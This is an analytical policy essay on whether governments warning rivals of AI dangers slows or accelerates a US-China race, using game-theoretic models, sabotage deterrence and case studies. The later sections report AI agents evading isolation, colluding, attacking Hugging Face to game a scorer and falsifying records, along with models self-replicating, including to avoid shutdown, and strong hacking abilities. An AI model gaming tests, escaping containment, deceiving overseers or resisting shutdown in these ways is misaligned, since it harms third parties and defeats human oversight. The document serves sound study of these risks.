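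The bottom row depends on a simplifying assumption, listed among the RAND model's limitations, that two countries accelerating are no more dangerous than one. For some hazards that seems wrong. A model that escapes control in Shanghai can do damage whatever happens in California. Suppose each country's race carries an independent 5 per cent chance of disaster. The combined risk is 9.75 per cent if both race and 5 per cent if the rival holds back. The rival's r is then 0.0475, its expected loss from racing is 47.5 against a gain of 30, and it should choose restraint even if the Americans race on. I think this is the best case for hazard warnings. It requires the rival to see its own laboratories as a separate source of danger, which is why it matters so much whose systems are at fault.

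The case for expecting a warning to slow a rival is weaker when many developers share a single risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that each gain from arriving earlier but bear only part of the danger their speed adds. In an illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories get through the critical period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If only one laboratory holds back, it achieves much less than the common rule would and does not slow the race, because the others still gain as much as before from speeding up.

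### Pacing, and the time it takes to detect cheating

Real competitors watch each other and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where two firms can change their speed of development at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum. Safety research advances at a constant fraction g of that maximum speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any time, and the risk can grow as the firm gets further ahead of safety research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

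Each firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its competitor's. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger of racing by the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth the same as it is in the model, starting from the edge of what is safe. They compare both firms always racing with what they call pacing, in which firms that are level advance only as fast as safety research once they reach the edge. The last column of the table applies their formulas to one of their examples, where α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half.

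| Effective hazard | What can last | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing from the edge of safety | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not universal racing | Above 1 |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get by racing together instead of pacing. If the danger is smaller than that, neither will hold back for long. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the danger is larger than that, the leading firm gains by slowing for a while, even if its competitor never does.

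In between, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. At an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 (per unit of its initial profit) by racing against a competitor that always races, and 0.3396 if it paces until the competitor catches up and then resumes racing. Racing yields only about 1.5 per cent more, but that is enough to keep the race going. If the competitor would pace too, the same firm would rather slow down. A warning that raised the effective hazard from 0.4 to 0.9 would therefore make pacing possible but not certain, and one that raised it above 1 would do more to encourage pacing.

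In the pacing pattern, only the leader slows down at first. The firm behind races at full speed until it catches up, and then both slow down together. In the model, the danger depends on the more advanced firm, so a laggard that slows down gives up profit without making anyone safer. If the United States were ahead and warned China of a shared danger, the equivalent would be for American developers to slow down while Chinese ones closed the gap, and it is hard to imagine Washington offering that.

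How long cheating stays hidden also matters. In a second version of the model, rivals can't see a firm's internal progress until it deploys the result, after a fixed delay. A firm that cheats on pacing can race unseen during the delay and keep the lead it gains. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed, a six-month delay gives the cheating firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. When danger is high, pacing holds however long the delay is. When danger is intermediate, it holds only if the delay is short enough, and when danger is low, it fails with any delay.

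Joint racing, by contrast, is an equilibrium in this second version for any delay, however high the danger. This is consistent with the third row of the table because the two versions apply different tests. The version with a delay starts with the firms level and tests only whether one of them would do better with a different plan from the outset. Neither would, because its competitor would still advance the frontier just as fast. The main version also requires a firm's plan to make sense if it finds itself ahead, and a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger on its own. Two level rivals can therefore stay stuck in a race that a clear leader would have reason to slow.

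Fudenberg and Koh model firms rather than states, but they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The firms in their model care only about lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting wider losses would make pacing easier. Rendall and colleagues stress that loss of control threatens both countries, so a government that counts its own citizens' lives should be more cautious than such a firm.

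Power is also more relative than profit. Two firms that both advance can both get richer, but two armies that both advance may be no better off. That would put β close to α and push the lower cutoff towards zero, so pacing could last at much lower levels of danger. But the upper cutoff would stay the same, so racing could last too, and the outcome would depend on trust in a wider range of cases.

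Governments would probably also find it harder to detect each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, working inside companies, could shorten the delay before competitors learn of each other's progress. For a similar arrangement, governments would have to let foreigners, or someone both sides trusted, see work they regard as vital to national security.

### Whether the safety gained is worth the lost position

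A rival may accept everything so far and still think that leading is worth the risk. In the racing test, this depends on V, about which governments and experts disagree enormously. Rendall and colleagues cite some writers who think the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world, and others who expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If V is 500 instead of 100, the gain from racing is 150, so a warning that raises the expected loss from 20 to 50 would not change the rival's decision. If the rival expects to copy the leader within months, V might be 20, and it had no reason to race even before the warning.

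Hostility has a similar effect. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states competing to deploy a technology that could harm them both. Each state learns more over time and decides in each period whether to deploy and how powerful a version to use. More powerful versions are more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. The model measures enmity by how bad losing to the other state would be compared with a disaster. Greater enmity never lowers the risk of disaster in this model. The more hostile the states are, the more dangerous the most powerful version has to be before they will hold back from using it.

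A rival's response also depends on how precisely testers can locate the danger. If they know that the next step in capability will cause a disaster, r for that step is close to 1 and nobody would take it. But if they know only that the disaster lies somewhere in the next fifty steps, each equally likely, the next step adds just 0.02, and a rival with the original numbers takes it. If it survives and each further step offers the same gain, it continues until the risk of one more step passes 0.03. That happens after seventeen steps, and the chance of meeting the disaster within those steps is 34 per cent. Everyone in this example believes the warning, but uncertainty about which step will cause the disaster is enough to keep them going.

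A warning that "models like this are becoming dangerous" will therefore probably do less to slow a rival than one that names a test and the level at which models become dangerous. AI testers seldom know that level, though. They can report how often a model deceived them in trials, but not how much more capable it would have to be before the deception became uncontrollable.

### When a warning comes with a remedy

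Governments that warn each other of a danger might also share a way to reduce it. But making a technology safer also makes it more tempting to use, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation.

Under the racing test, a safety fix can lead a rival to start racing again. After the warning, r was 0.05 and the rival chose restraint. If the sender adds a fix that halves the danger to 0.025, the expected loss from racing falls to 25, which is less than the gain of 30, so the rival races again. The fix therefore raises the rival's own contribution to the chance of disaster from zero to 2.5 percentage points, even though it makes racing safer. The fix may also make the sender's systems safer, so the total chance of disaster could still fall, though not necessarily.

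Stafford and colleagues find the same thing in their fuller model. In one example with fairly low enmity, one state is ahead and the other behind, and the outcome depends on the chance of disaster each time a state deploys the most powerful version it can build. If this chance is above about 20 per cent, both states can hold off in equilibrium while the gap lasts, and if the laggard catches up, they use a less powerful version that they understand better. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard can still hold off. Below about 17 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to deploy the most powerful version at every stage. A safety improvement that lowers the chance of disaster per deployment from just above 17 per cent to just below it therefore raises the overall chance that the race ends in disaster.

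The effect reverses once the technology is safe enough that both states deploy the most powerful version at every stage. Further safety improvements then only reduce the danger. Hostile states reach this point at higher levels of danger, so safety insights are more likely to help when enmity is high and to backfire when it is low. If the United States and China are already racing as fast as they can, sharing a partial fix is probably worth doing.

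In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep to the safe limit can then advance more quickly, but reducing the danger of going a given distance beyond that limit makes racing easier to sustain. A better way to detect deception might have either effect, depending on whether developers used it to find out when to stop or to reassure themselves that they could carry on.

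Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until the remedy can substantially reduce the danger. A government that delays a warning for this reason leaves a rival that is already racing exposed in the meantime. If the rival later learns that a partial fix existed, it will have one more reason to doubt the next warning.

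## Why a warning of a valuable ability might make a rival speed up

News of a useful ability can undo the caution that news of a danger produced. In the earlier example, a warning of danger led the rival to choose restraint because racing then had an expected loss of 50 and an expected gain of 30. Suppose the sender then reports that one of its models can break into defended networks, and the rival decides that leading in AI is worth 200 instead of 100. Racing still adds 0.3 to the rival's chance of leading, so its expected gain doubles to 60. That exceeds the expected loss, which is still 50, so the rival races again.

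The value of leading is the difference between being ahead and being behind. A report can therefore encourage racing by making the ability look more useful, success look more likely, or being without the ability look more dangerous. In the table, each of these changes alone raises the expected gain from 30 to 60.

| What the rival concludes | Worth of being ahead | Worth of being behind | Value of leading (V) | Chance of leading that racing adds (a) | Expected gain from racing |
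|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 110 | 10 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| The ability is more useful than it thought | 210 | 10 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 |
| The ability is easier to get than it thought | 110 | 10 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| A state without the ability is in danger | 110 | −90 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 |

A rival's reason for speeding up matters because a government that fears being behind might settle for a good defence, while one that wants to use the ability itself would not.

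### The size of the prize

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Enmity is the harm a state suffers by losing to the other, much as in Stafford and colleagues' model. It is high if the states are bitter rivals or if the technology would change the balance of power. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states developing a new fighter jet to take few safety risks even against a bitter rival, because coming second does little harm. In this model too, higher enmity never makes states more careful.

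*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) reaches a similar result with a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", meaning destabilising weapons that come with breakthroughs towards AGI, strengthens the incentive to compete.

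These results follow from payoffs that the modellers chose, so we can't infer from them how much a real government would revise its estimate of the prize. A crossing report may also have a smaller effect, because by the time Washington reports an automated hacker, an American company has one and Beijing can no longer be first. If Beijing builds its own a year later, it gets a useful tool but no monopoly, and American companies may already have repaired the weaknesses that the tool exploits.

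The main prize left is the next ability, so a report should have a stronger effect if the reported ability helps its owner get further ones. AI research automation is the clearest example, since a state that has it may improve all its other systems faster.

### If a competitor can do it

*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models competition between firms that don't know how quickly research effort turns into success. When one firm completes an intermediate stage, its rival falls further behind and becomes less likely to win. But the rival also learns that the project may be easier than it feared, a reaction Choi sums up as "If you can do that, why not me?" Whether the rival is encouraged or discouraged depends on which effect is larger.

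The racing test can account for both effects. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that it is possible to build a reliable automated hacker. If it is possible, racing would add 0.6 to the rival's chance of leading, so a is 0.3. The report proves that it is possible, which alone would raise a to 0.6. But the report also shows that the sender is ahead, which reduces how much racing would help. If a is then 0.55, the expected gain is 55 and the rival races. If a is 0.4, the expected gain is 40 and the rival still holds back.

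Silence can slow a rival down. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, find that firms which keep working without success become more pessimistic, spend less and may give up. A warning might therefore revive a foreign programme that was close to cancellation. Choi suggests that his model may explain why firms sometimes shelve their own innovations, probably because using them would encourage competitors.

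In older models of research races, the follower often gave up or slowed down once the leader pulled ahead. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, lets firms build up knowledge during the race and finds that, under some conditions, the firm that is behind tries to catch up. So a rival might try harder when it learns that it is behind, even if it learns nothing new about what is possible.

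The firms in Choi's model all learn about the same project, but two countries' AI projects may differ too much for this assumption to hold. For example, if an American company succeeded because it had computing power that Chinese companies can't get because of export controls, Beijing would learn only that the ability is possible with enough chips.

The news also has to surprise the rival. A rival that was already 95 per cent sure the ability was possible would have put *a* at 0.57 and its expected gain at 57, so it would have been racing before the report arrived. News that an ability is possible therefore probably matters most to states some way behind the frontier, which are also the least likely to win.

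### What rivals learn about their relative position

A state that fears it is behind will want to know how far behind it is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that better information about rivals can make a race more dangerous, even though governments often overestimate their rivals and so might be expected to calm down when they learn more.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A losing team gets 1 minus its enmity if the winner succeeds, so a team with an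 enmity of 1 is indifferent between a competitor's success and a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors compare three conditions:

- **No information.** Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams choose the same level of safety.
- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability. A strong team can afford to be careful because it will probably win anyway, while a weak team takes more risks.
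- **Public information.** Everyone knows every team's capability. The leader's safety now depends on the gap between it and the second team.

With public information, the leader is as careful as it can be without giving the second team a reason to overtake. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. The leader's safety level in equilibrium is the gap divided by enmity, or 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, so winning would be worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, it would gain. A leader that is only slightly ahead therefore takes almost no safety precautions.

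The next table applies their formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk of disaster, no information | Risk, private information | Risk, public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The risk disappears when the teams learn that they are far apart and more than triples when they learn that they are close. Close races are fairly common, so the average risk is higher with public information. With private information, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, which happens less often. If μ rises from 2 to 4, so that skill matters more and cutting safety matters less, the average risk falls to about 8 per cent with private information but only to 23 per cent with public information.

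People usually cite this result, but the same formulas can also give the reverse. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 78 per cent with private information and 67 per cent with public. Armstrong and colleagues mention this exception and suggest encouraging teams to share more information when both enmity and the importance of capability are low.

### Why luck in research changes the result

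Emery-Xu, Park and Trager keep most of this model but drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, so in their version a higher score only improves a state's chances, by an amount that depends on a number they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 73 per cent at 10 and 99 per cent at 50. As decisiveness rises without limit, their model approaches Armstrong and colleagues'.

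States in a close race have less reason to cut safety when luck helps decide the winner. In the earlier model, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. With luck involved, the same cut only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, and the state still faces the extra risk of disaster if it wins. States that know they are nearly equal in capability become much more careful as luck matters more. States that know only their own capability also become more careful, but more slowly.

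In one simulated race with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer below that. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the same model, concludes that Armstrong and his co-authors' warning about public information holds only when decisiveness is high.

That comparison averages over all possible pairs of states, but the leading developers in the United States and China are probably closer to each other than two states picked at random. For two exactly equal states that both know they are equal, with an enmity of 0.9, the model gives a risk of zero at a decisiveness of 2, 56 per cent at 5 and 78 per cent at 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect public information to be worse than private information when states are close. A policy of openness could therefore lower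 the risk on average but raise it for the two countries that matter most here.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in the early stages of a new technology, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the technology improves on an existing one. The fairly predictable gains from larger training runs make the AI race look decisive, but more efficient methods sometimes let a company with fewer chips catch up.

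Armstrong and his co-authors also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. This is optimistic for AI, because the loser's models could escape control too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser contribute to the danger, risk rises in all three conditions, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. If enmity is 0.9 and the winner and loser contribute equally, states that know nothing about capabilities choose only 55 per cent as much safety as when only the winner can cause a disaster, provided they were already taking some risk. The earlier model may therefore overstate the danger of openness and understate the danger of the race as a whole.

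### Two Soviet announcements

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with real technology races. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped that the United States would think it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had over 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented the build-up.

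The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in the same month. This time the whole world could see the evidence, and the two countries were close. President Eisenhower gave new priority to the delayed American programme, which put a satellite into orbit four months later.

The model can explain both cases, since the missile race involved secret capabilities and an apparently large gap, while the space race involved public capabilities and a small one. But the two announcements came from the same government in the same month, and the United States sped up after both. Soviet technology in general may simply have alarmed American officials. The missile case is still a useful warning that a government boasting without proof can provoke a competitor without persuading it that the race is lost.

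These models also differ from a real notification because information in them is already secret or already public, and nobody decides what to reveal. A real sender chooses which crossings to report and when, so a suspicious rival will wonder what it left out. The sender also cannot recreate the models' safest condition by keeping quiet, because in that condition states do not know even their own capabilities.

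### An experiment on risk and race position

People may not behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people in a race respond more to the level of risk or to their competitor's actions. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 of them, from 172 pairs, in their main analysis.

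Each participant played a company racing against one rival. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. Every Unsafe choice increased the risk of a setback, which would make the winner lose everything they had earned in the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a setback risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

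From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but participants were not. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices either. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often in simple comparisons, so people did not ignore risk altogether.

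After these predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people copied each other. A participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, depending on the statistical model. In the type of analysis they had planned, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

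The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was significant in one model (p = 0.048) but not in another that left out participants' first-round choices (p = 0.113). But among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people match a competitor's risky behaviour than that falling behind makes them reckless.

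If governments behave similarly, a report about a dangerous ability would be more provocative when it shows that the sender is developing the ability as fast as it can than when the sender has paused. But the experiment differed greatly from that situation. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody faced a shared disaster. All participants could also see both players' positions throughout, so the experiment did not test how people respond to learning that a competitor is ahead.

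### Why near-equals might race less

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that two countries close in AI ability should race less. They wrote after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched recent American ones and prompted many Americans to call for racing harder.

They compare the situation to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts at the beginning, may sensibly run. Two runners who both start at the beginning should agree to cancel the race if they can. Suppose each country values dominance at 100, being dominated at −100 and a truce at 0. A country with a 90 per cent chance of winning expects 80 from racing, so it refuses a truce. At even odds it expects 0, so it prefers the truce if it dislikes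 risk at all.

Goldstein and Salib also consider races with momentum, where each step ahead is worth more than the last. Momentum gives the leader a reason to push harder, but evenly matched rivals gain little from their first few steps, especially since the other side can match them. This reason for restraint weakens once a country has automated AI research, because that ability is the most likely to turn a small lead into a large one. A rival that learns of this from a report could conclude that the early, low-value part of the race is over.

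Armstrong and his co-authors find close races the most dangerous, while Goldstein and Salib think close races give rivals the best reason to stop. They disagree mostly about whether stopping together is possible. In the formal models, each side chooses its safety level alone and somebody always wins. Goldstein and Salib agree that if winning and losing were the only options, a runner should "run like mad". To make a truce possible, they propose a joint US-China laboratory that stays at the frontier, with transparency about the most powerful models.

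The argument is about what countries should do, but its proponents describe an American reaction to DeepSeek that was the opposite. The argument also works best with two competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms and finds that, above a critical number, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Even if two governments agreed to a truce, each might still have to stop several companies from breaking it.

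### Conceding or building defences

A rival that learns it is far behind might give up on leading. In the racing test, suppose a report doubles the value of leading to 200 but also convinces the rival that racing would add only 0.1 to its chance of leading. Its expected gain from racing is then 20, well below its expected loss of 50, so it does not race. Khrushchev wanted this reaction. A rival is less likely to give up if it thinks being behind would be a catastrophe. If leading is worth 1,000 to the rival, the same 0.1 gives an expected gain of 100, which exceeds the expected loss, so it races.

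A state can concede in this sense without closing its programme. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that is far behind stays in the race but stops cutting safety to catch up. They suggest that agreements to share technology or make other transfers could help identify such states and keep them from racing.

A rival whose main motive is fear can also defend itself instead of racing. In the last row of the first table, the report lowers the worth of being behind to −90. If better network security raises that to −40, the value of leading falls to 150 and the expected gain from racing falls to 45. That is below the expected loss of 50, so in this example the rival goes back to restraint, even though the defence has removed only half of the new threat.

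A sender could make this response more likely by describing the kinds of weakness its model exploits, so that the rival can repair them. The same details might help the rival attack countries that have not yet repaired theirs. A rival can also defend itself much more easily against a specific ability, such as network intrusion, than against a general lead in AI research, where it has no particular weakness to repair.

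### Sabotage

A rival that can't catch up or defend itself might try to stop the sender instead. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would do this. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, saying that a superpower would threaten to sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

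The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Possible attacks range from secretly degrading a training run to cyberattacks and, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. If each side expects the other to attack, neither makes an open bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* points out that a race speeds up both sides, while such deterrence would slow both down.

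AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* lists clear escalation protocols, transparency about AI infrastructure, and data centres away from cities as requirements for a stable arrangement. On this view, showing a rival what one is doing can prevent a conflict even when the technology is valuable. For example, if Beijing can see that a large American data centre only runs consumer services, it has no reason to attack.

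AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether states can see enough of each other's AI progress. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms are not, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American policymakers. A government could mistake a cloud computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it, or miss a real one. If breakthroughs come quickly, each side may feel pressure to strike before it has good information. Spying can provide better information, but it also helps the spying state copy what it finds.

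Notifications could reduce that last problem, since a government can describe a project without handing over its methods. But their effect would depend heavily on timing and content. A government can remove a reason for sabotage by telling a rival that a new data centre is not training a frontier model. If it instead reports that a model has begun to automate AI research, it might give the rival a reason for sabotage, because the rival could conclude that sabotage would work for only a few more months. A government that expected this reaction would be tempted to delay the message until its project was safe from attack.

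According to *Against racing to AGI*, if frontier projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack and would be dangerously unstable. A rival that could once have slowed a training run without killing anyone would have to either accept the other side's lead or start a war.

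## Crossings that reveal a danger and an advantage together

A government may be unable to warn a rival about some dangerous AI systems without also revealing what they can do. A model that deceives its developers has to anticipate what they will check and give an account that passes. A model that escapes from a test environment has to find weaknesses in the computers meant to contain it. Intelligence services value both skills. If only skilled systems are dangerous, every warning of a shared danger also reveals a useful ability, and no crossing is purely hazard-revealing.

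### Whether a dangerous system has to be a skilled one

OpenAI's experience partly supports this argument. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task in a way its developers did not intend. Most cases are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website, but the company has seen the cheating grow more complex as its models have improved. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers also doubt that better security alone will prevent further escapes as agents become more capable.

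The same OpenAI post includes a counterexample from about a decade ago. An agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly for points instead of finishing the race. It was pursuing an aim its developers did not intend, but it had no military value.

A system can misbehave without any strategically useful skill, though it usually needs some skill to do serious damage. The main exception is a weak system in charge of something important. If a government let a mediocre model run part of its power grid, a simple fault could cause a disaster.

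A weak model can also give early warning of a fault in a common training method, since later, more capable models trained the same way may share it. A government that reported the fault at that stage would reveal little of strategic value. But its rival would have less reason to worry, because it would have to take that government's word that the fault will persist in stronger models.

### The Fudan claim about self-replication

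In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that two fairly weak models had already crossed one of the most widely accepted red lines, self-replication. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B tools for running commands on a computer. They told each model to replicate itself on the same device, then let it run without help. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

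OpenAI and Google had reported that their own, stronger models could not self-replicate. Pan and colleagues used much the same method, but their software also prompted the model to plan three steps ahead. They warned that self-replication could lead to an uncontrolled population of AI systems, and called for international cooperation to prevent it.

Critics thought the task was too easy to justify the alarm. In the forum thread *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), which shares the paper's title, Joseph Miller called this kind of replication "just another programming task" and saw no clear link between it and self-improvement. Will Howard pointed out in the same thread that ordinary computer viruses have long been able to copy themselves.

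Details of the experiment support the critics. The models were following an instruction, they had access to their own files, and nobody tried to stop them. In one failed trial, the system shut down the program running its own model. The researchers also showed a system copying itself to avoid a shutdown, but only after they had added code that told it to do so when the shutdown signal arrived. None of this is evidence that the models had any tendency to escape, although neither ever refused the instruction.

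Later work has not settled the question. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), repeated the claim that current systems had passed the red line. A review of the evidence, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rated the follow-up "weakly plausible" as evidence of autonomous replication. It rated a second study, which tested many of the separate skills involved, "weakly implausible". Neither study showed a model that could keep replicating in realistic conditions, where it would have to acquire computing power and avoid detection.

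A foreign government would have learned almost nothing of strategic value from the Fudan result, because anyone could already download both models. The result is about as close as any published case comes to a crossing that reveals only a danger. But critics doubted the danger because the ability was so simple, which also made it not worth copying.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is nearly the opposite case, a highly skilled model whose published cyber tests did not depend on any misbehaviour. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and said its hacking abilities made it too dangerous for public release. The company gave about 50 organisations access so they could find and repair weaknesses in important software, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious weaknesses, including some in every major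 operating system and web browser.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos completed 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any at that level before April 2025. Mythos also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take people 20 hours. It finished the attack in three out of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

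A foreign government could learn from these figures that a model could carry out a long attack by itself and that an American company had got there first. It could also infer that more computing per attempt might give better results, because the model's performance was still improving when it reached the institute's limit. In May, the institute reported that a newer version had finished the same simulation in six attempts out of ten, and a second simulation, which the first version had failed, in three out of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

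In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened this estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A government that had planned on the old estimate would have had less time than it expected to catch up or to repair its networks.

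A careful reader would also have noticed that the simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A government that saw only the headlines might therefore have overestimated the ability.

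On balance, the Mythos disclosure revealed mainly an advantage. The published tests provided little evidence about loss of control, because the testers had explicitly directed the model to attack. The shared danger was that the ability would spread. Just Security warned that models like Mythos could put high-end hacking within reach of criminal groups and many more governments, and reported that at least one group had already gained unauthorised access through one of Anthropic's vendors. Criminals with such a tool would threaten hospitals in both Shanghai and Chicago. But most of the organisations given early access for defence were American, so a Chinese official could reasonably have thought the danger fell more heavily on China. Just Security expected the disclosure to raise the stakes of the race for Chinese companies and also to give Beijing more reason to negotiate.

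### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence that a danger and an ability can be hard to separate. OpenAI and a small group of outside investigators published separate accounts of it on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could get it to accept answers obtained by cheating.

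The danger was clear, since agents had gone beyond their task and attacked another company though no person had told them to. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current models made loss-of-control incidents possible. It also identified conditions that other developers could avoid. For example, 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved, and some of these were impossible. A Chinese laboratory that gives its agents impossible tasks has a reason to check for the same behaviour.

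The evidence of deception was weaker than some headlines suggested. Agents falsified records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, always on a small scale. But according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were mostly trying to fool a scoring program. Some agents also refused to join in once they saw what the others were doing.

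The same accounts also described a formidable ability. OpenAI said its models, without sufficient safeguards, could now find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, and that many other models, including open ones, would soon be comparable. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. ChinaTalk reported that some Chinese commentators stressed the loss of control, while others stressed how cheap such attacks could become.

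A state would want this ability less if it could not control the agents. The agents kept attacking for days to get past a check that OpenAI's scorer did not actually run, and they sometimes got in each other's way. If a military used similar agents, they might attack a country it had no quarrel with. This misbehaviour makes the skill less valuable, which weakens the argument that a warning about a skilled system must tempt the rival.

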